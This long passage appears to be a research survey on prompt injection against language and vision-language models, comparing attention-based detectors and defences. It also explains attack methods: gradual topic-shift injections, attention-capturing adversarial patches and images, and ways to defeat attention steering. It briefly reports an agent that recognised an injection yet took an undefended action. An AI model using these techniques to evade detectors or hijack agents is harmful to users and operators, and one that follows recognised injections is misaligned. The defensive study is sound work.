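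In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee reported testing the detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the data an agent retrieves. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data, and fixed a bug in the public code that misplaced the boundaries between the two. With heads chosen on synthetic sentences, as in the original method, the average AUROC over five models was 0.97 on deepset but 0.57 on AgentDojo, close to chance. AgentDojo scores ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2-1.5B to 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate clean prompts as more suspicious than attacked ones.

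The AgentDojo figures come from 51 samples, 25 from banking tasks and 26 from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. GPU memory limited the test to these two groups. A sample this small can't establish how well the detector performs on agent tasks in general, but the drop from 0.97 is large. The score also fell on InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, which contains attacks on agents with many different tools. The average there was 0.72.

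Kawasaki and Lee also propose a replacement, AttnDA, which uses every head and learns how much weight to give each. A head's weight in the classifier is approximately

wₕ = (mₕ − bₕ) / (uₕ + vₕ)

where mₕ and bₕ are the head's average focus scores on malicious and benign training prompts, and uₕ and vₕ are the variances of those scores. The classifier multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and adds up the results. A higher sum means a more suspicious prompt.

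For example, a head whose focus score averages 0.6 on benign prompts and 0.2 on attacked ones, with a variance of 0.01 in each group, gets a weight of −20. A second head, whose average rises from 0.3 to 0.5 under attack with a variance of 0.02 in each group, gets a weight of +5. A typical benign prompt then scores −20 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = −10.5, and a typical attack scores −20 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.5 = −1.5. Both heads contribute to the difference, but Attention Tracker could not use the second one because it selects only heads whose focus falls under attack.

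The table compares the two methods by average AUROC over the five models. In the last two columns, the training data came from the same benchmark as the test data.

| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, synthetic data | AttnDA, synthetic data | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
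| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

LLMail-Inject contains attacks on a simulated email assistant. Its clean emails are the attack emails with the injection removed, so they are shorter, which may have helped both detectors tell them apart.

AttnDA clearly beats Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, but only when it has trained on AgentDojo. When trained on any of the other data, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65 on AgentDojo. Its score of 0.94 after training on AgentDojo is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00 and accounts for the small test set but not for the small number of training examples. On the two benchmarks where injections were already easy to detect, Attention Tracker, the simpler method, did better.

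Classifiers that use activations instead of attention can also transfer poorly. Kawasaki and Lee trained another classifier on the models' last-layer activations. It scored 0.91 on AgentDojo when trained on that benchmark, but averaged 0.58 over all combinations in which the training and test benchmarks differed. Attention Tracker averaged 0.75 and AttnDA 0.79 over those combinations. They suggest that activations contain more details of particular texts than attention does, such as keywords, and that a classifier can mistake these for signs of an attack.

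### Why the signal changes

Prompt length is one likely reason for the failure on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee plotted focus scores against prompt length for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The AgentDojo prompts were much longer than the deepset ones, and the scores of clean and attacked AgentDojo prompts largely overlapped. On deepset, clean prompts had visibly higher scores than attacked ones.

The signs of AttnDA's weights suggest a reason besides length why it succeeds with the same focus scores. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, nearly all the heads in Qwen2-1.5B attended less to the instruction during an attack, as Attention Tracker assumes. But on AgentDojo, 41.7% of the heads attended more to the instruction relative to the data. Attention Tracker ignores these heads, while AttnDA can learn from them. With AgentDojo as the training data, Attention Tracker reached an AUROC of 0.44 on this model and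 AttnDA reached 0.88.

A head's focus score can rise without the head attending more to the user's task. The score is a ratio, so it also rises when attention moves from the data to the chat template. Differences between the clean and attacked tool results could also affect the score. For example, if the clean results in a small sample happened to be longer, the instruction would get a smaller share of attention there for that reason alone. Comparing each attacked tool result with a copy in which harmless text of equal length replaces the injection would rule this out.

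The weights on individual heads are not reliable enough to interpret. Kawasaki and Lee refitted AttnDA on 200 random resamples of the AgentDojo training data, and the weights of about a quarter of the heads did not keep a stable sign. They also compared the overall pattern of weights between benchmarks, using a similarity score where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. AgentDojo scored 0.06 to 0.17 against the other datasets and 0.80 against resamples of itself. Injections therefore seem to affect different heads in agent tasks than in the other datasets, although this analysis covers only one small model.

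### Detecting an injection and detecting that it worked

In all the AUROC figures so far, an input counts as an attack if it contains an injected instruction, whether or not the model follows it. Gupta and Tembey separated the two cases in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, also from October 2026. They compared five internal signals on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

In every prompt, the user's message contained one labelled field for the task, often a request to summarise a document, and another for the outside content. There were 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 benign prompts. GPT-5.6-luna judged each answer twice, and a further pass settled disagreements and uncertain cases. An attack counted as successful only if the answer materially carried out the injected instruction. Quoting, translating or warning about the instruction did not count. 800 attacks succeeded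 on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

The five detectors look at different parts of the model's computation:

- Attention Tracker uses 19 selected heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma.
- PIShield reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. A linear classifier, trained on clean and injected examples, decides whether the prompt contains an injection.
- The role-confusion score adapts the role probes of Ye and colleagues. It measures how far the model represents the outside content as if it were a system prompt.
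- The exposure probe, a method by Dong and colleagues, reads the residual stream just before the answer. Its training data consists of agent runs, with labels for whether the latest tool result contained an injection.
- J-Lens, from Anthropic, translates internal activations into words. The detector looks for concepts such as "injection" and "fraud". It also uses tokens from the answer, so it can't always raise an alarm before the model responds.

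The table gives each detector's AUROC for successful and failed attacks, both against the same benign prompts.

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
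| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Of the five detectors, Attention Tracker best separated successful attacks from benign prompts on both models, and PIShield best separated failed attacks. This difference doesn't show in their overall AUROCs on Qwen, which are almost the same at 0.794 and 0.793. Overall AUROC also depends on the share of attacks that succeed. If 90% of the attacks on Qwen had succeeded, the same results for each type of attack would give Attention Tracker an overall AUROC of 0.92 and PIShield 0.66. If only 10% had succeeded, the figures would be 0.72 and 0.87.

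Gupta and Tembey explain the pattern by what each detector measures. PIShield is trained to detect whether a prompt contains an injection. A blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise but may also be easy for it to reject, so the attacks with the strongest signal tend to fail. Attention Tracker measures how much the last token attends to the outside content. A model has to use that content to follow an instruction inside it, so this signal should be stronger when the attack works.

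Recognising an injection does not always protect a model, though. Gupta and Tembey cite results from Dong and colleagues on 634 agent steps in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took an action that did nothing to defend against it. Developers therefore can't rely on a detector of such recognition to determine whether an agent is safe.

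Research on role confusion also links internal signals to attack success. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model's representation of the injected text least resembled a user's message, and 70% of the time when it most resembled one. Gupta and Tembey found a weaker separation, but they measured resemblance to a system prompt, so their finding does not contradict that result.

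Successful and failed attacks may differ in length, wording and source as well as in their effect on the model. When the original attacks succeeded too rarely, the researchers replaced some failures with successful versions that ended with a more insistent instruction, which might attract attention for reasons unrelated to the attack's success. These replacements make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% of those on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about 0.25 on both models, so the replacements are unlikely to explain most of it.

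PIShield was also at a disadvantage in this test. Zou and colleagues designed it to read the outside data without the user's task and detect whether that data contains any instruction. In their own tests, it flagged 0.5% of clean inputs and missed 1.4% of injections on average. Gupta and Tembey gave it the combined prompt, where even benign inputs contain an instruction because the user's task is one. The original design might handle successful attacks better than the version they tested, but a legitimate instruction in the data, such as a colleague's request in an email, can cause a false alarm.

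The choice of detector depends on the developer's purpose. A developer who wants to find out who is trying to attack a system, or to remove malicious documents from a collection, needs to detect failed attempts too. One who wants to stop an agent before it acts mainly needs to catch attempts that are about to succeed. Attention Tracker suits the second purpose better, because it can score the prompt before the model writes anything. But a high AUROC against benign prompts does not show that it can predict whether an attack will succeed, since failed attacks also score higher than benign prompts on average. A developer would also have to choose a threshold. *BASIS*, a defence from 2026, uses separate probes for the presence of an injection and for its success.

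### Why the two tests of Attention Tracker differ

The AUROCs of 0.57 on agent tasks and 0.949 on successful injections are not directly comparable, because Kawasaki and Lee counted every injected instruction as an attack, whether or not it succeeded. The corresponding figures from Gupta and Tembey are the overall ones, 0.794 for Qwen and 0.707 for Gemma. If most of the AgentDojo injections failed, the fairest comparison would be with the results for failed attacks, 0.691 and 0.636, which are not far above 0.57.

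Differences in the prompts explain some of the remaining gap between the results. Gupta and Tembey put the task and the outside content in clearly labelled fields, and their benign prompts use the same format. Their published examples are mostly short records, tickets and messages. AgentDojo's tool results are long, which reduces the focus score even without an attack. The models also differ. The AgentDojo test used models of up to 9 billion parameters, and its best result, 0.83, came from the largest. Showing how much each difference matters would require testing the same models on both sets of prompts and counting successes and failures separately.

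Both studies have links to companies that sell AI security. Kawasaki works at HiddenLayer, which sponsored the study, while Lee is at Oregon State University. Gupta and Tembey work at Operant AI. The companies have a commercial interest in prompt injection detection, although the detectors in these studies are research methods and are not presented as the companies' products.

### Changing the subject gradually

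An injected instruction stands out when it has nothing to do with the rest of the document. *TopicAttack* (2025) describes an attack that makes the change of subject gradual. The attacker has another language model write a conversation that starts with the document's subject and moves towards the attacker's over five exchanges. The attacker places this conversation in the document, followed by the injected instruction and a reminder meant to keep the target model's attention on that instruction. The attacker needs to know the document but not the user's question or the target model's weights.

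The attack's advantage over older ones is greatest against models trained to resist injections. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct without a defence, it succeeded in 96% of attempts on questions about Wikipedia articles, compared with 86% for the best of five older attacks. With SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to prefer the user's instruction, it still succeeded in 91%, while none of the older attacks exceeded 5%. The result depends heavily on the model, however, and against Llama3-8B-Instruct with the same defence, the new attack succeeded in less than 1% of attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the answer contained what the attacker wanted, even if it also answered the user's question.

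To explain the results, the researchers divided the average attention on the injected instruction by the average attention on the original one. Attacks with a higher ratio succeeded more often, and *TopicAttack* had the highest ratio both without a defence and with two kinds of defensive training. The model also assigned a higher probability to the injected instruction's words in their new context.

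These measurements again show a correlation, but comparing versions of the attack helps separate the effects of its parts. In a second set of questions, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with SecAlign followed the injection in 11% of attempts when the attacker used similar labels for the speakers but only a single invented reply. The gradual conversation raised this to 66%, and adding the reminder raised it to 94%. The conversation therefore accounts for much of the attack's success. It may work by drawing attention to the injected instruction, by making the instruction seem like a normal next request, or both. Testing an invented conversation of the same length that stays on one subject would show whether the gradual transition matters or whether any long conversation would have the same effect.

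If the attack works by taking attention from the user's instruction, a detector like Attention Tracker should catch it more easily than a clumsy injection. The experiments don't test this prediction, because none of their four defences reads attention weights. The invented conversation could complicate detection by lengthening the document with several hundred words of harmless text.

### The cost of reading attention

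Hung and colleagues say their detector adds negligible overhead, because the model already computes attention when it reads a prompt. This is roughly true of running time. Kawasaki and Lee measured an overhead of a few milliseconds, and Zou and colleagues measured 0.038 seconds per prompt for Attention Tracker and 0.033 for PIShield.

Memory is a bigger problem. Modern software computes attention in small blocks and discards the weights as it goes. Attention Tracker and AttnDA need those weights, so both switch to an older method that stores them in a full table for every head, with one row and one column per token. At 2,048 tokens, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes in Kawasaki and Lee's test. A classifier that reads activations needed 2.2 gigabytes.

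The tables grow with the square of the prompt's length. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, a model with 336 heads, the same number as Qwen2-1.5B, would need about 6.7 terabytes to store every head's table at two bytes per weight. Long tool results, which already weaken the detector's signal, therefore also need the most memory to check.

Most of this memory is unnecessary, because the detectors use only the last token's row in each table. For the same prompt, those rows would take about 67 megabytes. Kawasaki and Lee suggest computing only these rows but leave that to future work. Even with better software, customers of a closed model could use the detectors only if the company released the attention weights or a summary such as the focus score.

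## Images that capture attention

A picture can compete for attention in the same way as a malicious sentence, because Transformers turn images into tokens too.

A vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into equal squares called patches. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) gives the number of patches as N = hw / P² for an image of h by w pixels and patches P pixels wide. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. Each patch holds 768 colour values (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), which a learned matrix turns into one vector. In an image classifier, an extra class token collects information from the patches, and the model computes the label from that token's final vector. A standard ViT has no causal mask, so any patch can affect all the others from the first layer, wherever it is in the image.

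A convolutional network, the older standard for images, computes each value from a small window of the layer below, so a change to one region affects only nearby values at first and spreads further with each layer.

### One altered patch

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image in which the attacker chooses every pixel. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared its effect on DeiT-small, a vision Transformer, and ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size that they trained in the same way. When they altered one of the 196 patches, 0.5% of the image, DeiT-small mislabelled 61.5% of the images that both models had labelled correctly, while ResNet50 mislabelled 30.6%.

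Ordinary damage, such as noise or blur, had the opposite effect. With 96 patches corrupted, DeiT-small mislabelled 7.4% of images and ResNet50 mislabelled 18.2%. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. A ViT can give little weight to damaged patches, but an attacker can design a patch that draws its attention.

Results from two other architectures support this explanation. Swin Transformers restrict attention to local windows and were about as robust as convolutional networks. MLP-Mixer cuts images into the same patches but has no attention, and an altered patch fooled it only about 31% of the time.

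### Why ordinary attacks miss the attention weights

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, showed that standard patch attacks leave much of this weakness unused. A white-box attacker improves a patch in small steps by following the gradient, which estimates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The patch can change a head's output through its value vector or through the attention weights:

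change in output ≈ (change in weights) × values + weights × (change in values)

The softmax often makes the first term very small. If an altered patch competes with 196 other tokens and all have logit 0, the patch gets 0.5% of the attention. Raising its logit by 0.1 adds only 0.05 percentage points, although raising it by 8 would give the patch 94%. A search guided only by the effect of the next small step therefore gains little by starting to raise the logit. In most layers of the models that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, the first term was typically about a twentieth of the second. Ordinary attacks therefore mainly change what the patch contributes and do little to increase the attention it gets.

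Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, adds a reward for large dot products between the patch's key and the other tokens' queries. It measures these before the softmax, so raising a logit by 0.1 adds the same amount to the reward whether the patch has 0.5% of the attention or 50%. *Patch-Fool* (2022), developed at the same time, rewards the attention weights after the softmax. In Lovisotto and colleagues' comparison, which left out Patch-Fool's method for choosing the patch's position, Patch-Fool's objective reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 17.5%, while Attention-Fool's reduced it to 0.1%.

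One key can attract nearly all queries because, in trained models, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, far away. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving a key in that direction raises its dot product with all of them. Training also makes the query and key matrices amplify small changes. In the first layer of DeiT-B, the product of these matrices can scale a vector by a factor of 175, compared with 0.8 before training.

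The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that each model labelled correctly with the patch in the top left corner. For the models marked 384, which take larger images, the patch covered only 0.17% of the picture.

| Model | No attack | Ordinary attack | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
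| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

The attention term helped, but a better search method often helped more. The ordinary attack in the table already uses an improved search, which on its own lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 36.0% to 16.8%.

The comparison with convolutional networks also depends on where the patch is. With the patch in the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 31.1%, while DeiT-B-384 stayed above 42% under every version of the attack. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) found that another Transformer, XCiT-S, was more robust than both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which shows that Transformers are not all equally vulnerable. This result is compatible with Lovisotto and colleagues' explanation, because XCiT computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches.

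The results for DETR, an object detector, are better evidence that attention matters. DETR runs a convolutional network first and passes its output to a Transformer. Its accuracy score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100. For the version built on ResNet101, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered the score from 54.4 to 31.8 under the ordinary attack, and to 2.1 under a combined attack that added the attention term. The scoring excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the model was missing objects elsewhere in the image. An attack that rewarded only attention in the Transformer's first layer, regardless of the model's output, also lowered the score to 2.1. The ResNet50 version kept a higher score, 21.0, under the combined attack.

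### From pixels to answers

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder, usually a ViT, turns the picture into vectors, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the text. An attacker's image can therefore draw attention away from the user's words.

Images are easier to optimise than text because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, whereas GCG has to replace whole tokens. An attacker can also adjust all 150,528 colour values of a 224×224-pixel image at once.

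Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that altered images easily made models produce harmful text, while the text attacks of the time were unreliable. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4. The text attack came less close to its objective than the image attack, even though it used 12 times the computation and the image attack was limited to small pixel changes. The study warned that better text methods might narrow the gap, and GCG appeared the following month. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, still describe vision-language models as particularly susceptible to altered images.

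### One image for many questions

An attacker who publishes an altered image doesn't know what users will ask about it, and an image optimised for one question often fails with another. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens in InternVL-2.5-8B. During a successful attack, the answer's tokens attended more to the image than to the text in some middle-layer heads. In the cases they examined, this pattern persisted when the image also worked with a new question and broke down when the attack failed.

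Their method rewards the pattern directly. For each selected head, it divides the average attention on an image token by the average on a text token, and penalises the image if the ratio is too low. Images usually have many more tokens than questions, so the text gets little attention even at a ratio of one. With 300 image tokens and 30 text tokens, the text gets 9% of their combined attention at a ratio of one and 5% at a ratio of two. The question's wording should matter less as the answer draws less from it.

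Wang and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer matched the attacker's chosen sentence character for character. The table gives success rates in per cent for an ordinary image attack and for Attention Hijacking.

| Model | Original question | Rephrased question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
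| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69 → 98 | 52 → 86 | 24 → 67 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 93 → 98 | 34 → 97 | 4 → 96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27 → 88 | 12 → 79 | 2 → 66 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 96 → 98 | 83 → 89 | 30 → 65 |

The method also optimises each image on several questions at once, which could account for some of the gain, but an ablation on InternVL-2.5 shows that the attention term matters much more. With a refusal as the target sentence, the full method succeeded on 99.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 96.0% when it optimised on only one question and 14.0% without the attention term.

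Drawing more attention to the image may not be enough to control the answer. Another version of the objective, which pushed all attention evenly onto the image tokens, succeeded on only 20% of unrelated questions. Either the search failed to produce that pattern or the pattern did not control the answer.

The method also made models deny that a picture contained anything, and made them write extremely long answers that waste computation. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) instead uses an image to jailbreak the model by lowering its attention to its safety instructions.

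Attention Hijacking needs white-box access. Images made on InternVL-2.5 transferred poorly to the other three models, as did images from older attacks. Wang and colleagues report no tests on closed models. Different models have different image encoders and attention heads, so a pattern that controls one model may not appear in another.

An attack may have more success if any false detail helps it than if it has to produce an exact sentence, as Attention Hijacking does. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed images that make models describe things that are not there. The images induce attention sinks in the model's answer, often at punctuation marks, and the description tends to drift away from the picture after them. The attack increased hallucinated sentences by up to 10.9%, and the team reports that it transferred to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, two closed models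 of the time.

### Visual attention sinks

Even when there is no attacker, image tokens can also receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer. *See What You Are Told* (2025) introduced the term "visual attention sink" for such tokens. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and got at least 100 times its equal share of the attention on the image. Seven of the ten models they tested had strong sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens per image held 66% of the attention on the image.

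These tokens have keys that point in almost the same direction as the key of the language model's usual text sink. To test whether this causes the extra attention, the team copied the text sink's key onto eight random image tokens in four models. Those tokens then received 91–97% of the attention on the image, compared with at most 9% when they were given a random key of the same length.

Removing the matching part of the visual sinks' keys shifted their attention back to the text sink. Accuracy in the four models changed by at most three points, so the visual sinks had contributed almost nothing. The Gemma-4 models were an exception, since visual sinks do affect the output of the layers that attend only within a limited window. Most Gemma-4 layers are of this kind, and the window often excludes the text sink.

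The 2026 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* places visual sinks mainly in the early layers of the image encoder and the first stages of combining image and text. Zhang and colleagues' results point to the language model instead. Sinks took 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same image encoder but a different language model.

The attention term in Attention Hijacking ignores value vectors, so sink-like image tokens could also satisfy it without contributing anything to the output. This is unlikely to explain the successful attacks, because the other part of the objective rewards the target sentence. However, it is still unclear how much of the extra attention was needed.

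### Defences for images

If an attack depends on one patch taking most of the attention, limiting that patch's share should weaken the attack. Gu and colleagues divide all attention logits by a temperature above 1, which spreads the weights more evenly. In the example with 196 other tokens, a temperature of 2 reduces the share of a patch at logit 8 from 94% to 22%. Attention Sharpening, the defence against text jailbreaks, does the opposite by using a temperature below 1.

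Smoothing made ViTs more robust at several temperatures and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images. However, the attacks Gu and colleagues describe optimise only the classification error. Lovisotto and colleagues later showed that this objective neglects attention weights. An adaptive attacker would target the logits directly and try to reach 16 instead of 8, which would restore the 94% share.

*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) applies a similar idea to models that label every pixel. Its method suppresses the strongest attention and randomly drops some of the rest, so one patch has less effect on distant regions. The study reports better robustness against several patch attacks.

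Adversarial training trains a model on attacked images. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* found that adversarial training against small changes to the whole image also improved resistance to patches in every architecture tested. DeiT-S became the most robust of them, so its weakness was not inherent to its architecture.

*PatchCensor* (2021) offers a guarantee that also covers adaptive attacks. It runs the model repeatedly with different parts of the image masked from attention, so that at least one run excludes the adversarial patch. If every run gives the same label, the patch can't have changed it. The guarantee covers only one patch of limited size. For a 196-token image, masking each token in turn takes 196 runs, but masking every pair takes 19,110. *Filtered-ViT* proposes a defence against multiple patches, and *STRAP-ViT* (2026) applies random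 transformations to tokens it flags as suspicious.

These patch defences are poorly suited to Attention Hijacking, which slightly changes pixels across the whole image, so no small mask can exclude it. Capping individual attention weights may not help either, because 300 image tokens can receive 95% of the attention with about 0.3% each.

Simple image processing weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. On InternVL-2.5, JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 62.0%, and cropping lowered it to 74.0%. Wang and colleagues applied these changes only to finished images. An attacker who expects compression could include it in the search for an image and might see a smaller drop in success.

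## Defences that steer attention or separate instructions from data

Developers can blur or compress a picture and leave its subject recognisable, but deleting one word from a sentence can reverse its meaning. Defences against prompt injection therefore try to locate the injected words, shift attention back to the user's instruction, or teach the model to treat outside text only as information. The reported attack success rates for several of these defences are close to zero, but for some of them the rate rises sharply when an attack is designed for that defence.

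### Finding injected text by obeying it

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, use a model's obedience to expose an injection. Before the main model reads a document, a second model reads it under an instruction to do whatever the document says. If the document contains a command, the second model should attend strongly to it, and software can then delete the words that drew this attention:

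1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads the sanitising instruction and the document, and produces one token.
2. The software scores each document token k by the attention that the new token gives it. It averages the weights aₖₗₕ over the H heads h of each layer l and keeps the highest layer average: sₖ = maxₗ (1/H) Σₕ aₖₗₕ.
3. It smooths the scores along the text and merges nearby peaks into groups, because an injected instruction is usually a run of neighbouring tokens.
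4. If the top group contains a token with a score above 0.01, the software deletes the group. It repeats the process up to five times, in case the document contains several injections.

The exact wording of the sanitising instruction made little difference, as four versions all kept the success rate of a simple attack at 3–4%. Replacing the instruction with the user's own question lowered the score for answers about clean documents from 0.59 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second model then attended to the passages that answered the question, and the software deleted some of them.

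Geng and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from a benchmark with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. It reduced the success rates of five handwritten attacks and GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 27–100% to at most 4%. It removed less than one token on average from clean documents, whereas Attention Tracker flagged every clean document in the same tasks. Because the sanitising model is separate from the one that answers, the method also works with closed models. On code completion, it reduced attack success against GPT-4.1 from 73% to zero. It added about 0.6 seconds to a clean request that otherwise took 9.6 seconds, and two to three seconds to an attacked one.

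The method's main weakness is that it can't distinguish malicious instructions from ones the user needs. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, it cut attack success from 48% to 3%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the method had done harm, and 11 contained instructions that the task required, such as a request to pay a bill into a certain account. The method also leaves false statements in place, such as praise for a malicious software package, because they contain no command for the sanitising model to follow.

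### Refusing only the injections that would work

Many injections fail even without a defence, so a system that rejects every document containing one refuses some work the model would have done correctly. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict whether the model will follow an injection, and refuses only if the prediction is yes.

While the model reads the prompt, the software computes one ratio for each head:

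ρ = I / (I + D)

Here I is the attention that the last token gives to the developer's instruction, and D is the attention it gives to the data. Attention Tracker's public code uses the same ratio, but BASIS passes the ratios from all heads to two linear classifiers, an existence probe and a breach probe. The existence probe learns to tell clean prompts from injected ones. The breach probe, trained only on injected prompts, learns to tell successful attacks from failed ones. The system refuses a prompt only if both probes' scores exceed their thresholds.

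In Qwen3-8B, the existence probe relied on about ten heads per task and the breach probe on 100 to 300. Both BASIS and Attention Tracker detected injections with an AUROC of 1.00 on all six models. Predicting which injections would succeed was harder.

In sentiment classification with a plain prompt, 178 of 500 injections worked against Qwen3-8B. BASIS let eight of those through. It also refused 12.4% of the 322 that would have failed anyway, while Attention Tracker refused all 322. When the prompt put delimiters around the data, only 43 injections worked, but BASIS let nine of them (21%) through. The paper reports this as 1.8% because it divides by all 500 attacks. Across the six models, BASIS caught an average of 93% of successful attacks. It refused about 9% of the failed ones in sentiment classification and 31% in translation.

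Prompt design mattered as much as the detector. On the sentiment task, none of the 500 attacks worked against the two strongest prompt templates, which repeat the task after the data or add an explicit safety rule. This protection may not extend to long documents or other models. When Geng and colleagues repeated the instruction after a long document, their strongest handwritten attack still succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 42% to 98% of attempts, depending on the task.

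### Raising attention to trusted text

BASIS reads the attention weights without changing them. Attention steering changes them while the model runs. PASTA, a method from 2023, lets the user mark part of a prompt. In selected heads, it multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by a factor c below 1 and rescales all the weights so that they again sum to one. If C is the sum before rescaling, then

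new weight = old weight / C for marked tokens

new weight = c × old weight / C for unmarked tokens

The table shows this applied to the attacked head in the library notice example, with the user's request marked and c set to 0.1.

| Source | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a summary | 18% | 69% |
| Text about the library | 3% | 1% |
| Rival instruction | 70% | 27% |
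| System prompt and template | 9% | 3% |

The request now gets most of the attention. But the rival instruction still gets 23 times as much as the notice, because steering scales both by the same factor. The notice, which the model needs for its summary, gets even less attention than before. A stronger factor would further reduce the rival instruction's share, but also the notice's.

Multiplying a token's attention weight by 0.1 is equivalent to subtracting about 2.3 from its logit. An injection whose tokens score 2.3 higher would therefore regain its original attention relative to the request. Steering raises the logit an attacker needs by a fixed amount, and whether the attacker can reach it depends on how high a logit the head can produce.

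PASTA was designed to make models follow instructions more closely, not to resist attackers. Earlier results on jailbreaks suggest some caution, since Attention Sharpening, which also changes attention weights directly, stopped only about half of them. A useful test for prompt injection would mark only the user's instruction, include attacks designed against the steering, and measure how well the model still uses long documents.

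### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ (2024) and SecAlign (2025) train the model to separate instructions from data. Both use reserved special tokens, called delimiters, to mark where the trusted instruction and the outside data begin. A filter deletes these tokens from the data, so an attacker can't fake the end of the data section.

The delimiters mean nothing to a model until it learns to use them. StruQ starts with a base model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. It trains the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an instruction in the data section, where the correct response ignores that instruction. SecAlign starts with a model that already follows instructions and shows it two responses to each attacked prompt. The good response follows the trusted instruction and the bad one follows the injection. Its training method, direct preference optimisation,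 minimises

L = −log σ(β [ln(p(good) / p₀(good)) − ln(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

where p is a response's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one. StruQ's training rewards only the correct response, while SecAlign also pushes the wrong one down, which may be why SecAlign resisted attacks better.

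The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign used 208 examples from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions. An attack counted as successful if the model began its answer with a chosen word. According to the summary in *May I have your Attention?*, both defences reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero. GCG still succeeded in about 60% of attempts against StruQ but almost never against SecAlign.

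Meta-SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, did much worse on the long inputs that Geng and colleagues tested. Their strongest handwritten attack succeeded in 0% to 58% of attempts, depending on the task, and GCG succeeded in 85% to 100%. Without an attack, Meta-SecAlign also scored lower than the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on some tasks, with 0.24 instead of 0.42 on code completion and 0.23 instead of 0.32 on questions about research papers.

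### An attack on the attention of defended models

GCG's low success rate against SecAlign could mean that the model was robust or that the search was poor. *May I have your Attention?* tested the second possibility in July 2025 with an attack called ASTRA. It also compared GCG's use of the gradient to pick candidate tokens with picking them at random. On average, the gradient gave no significant advantage, and luck in the starting text mattered more.

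A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing a token is a large one. If the model has been trained to reject the injected instruction, the probability of the attacker's output may also barely change until several tokens are right, leaving little to guide the search.

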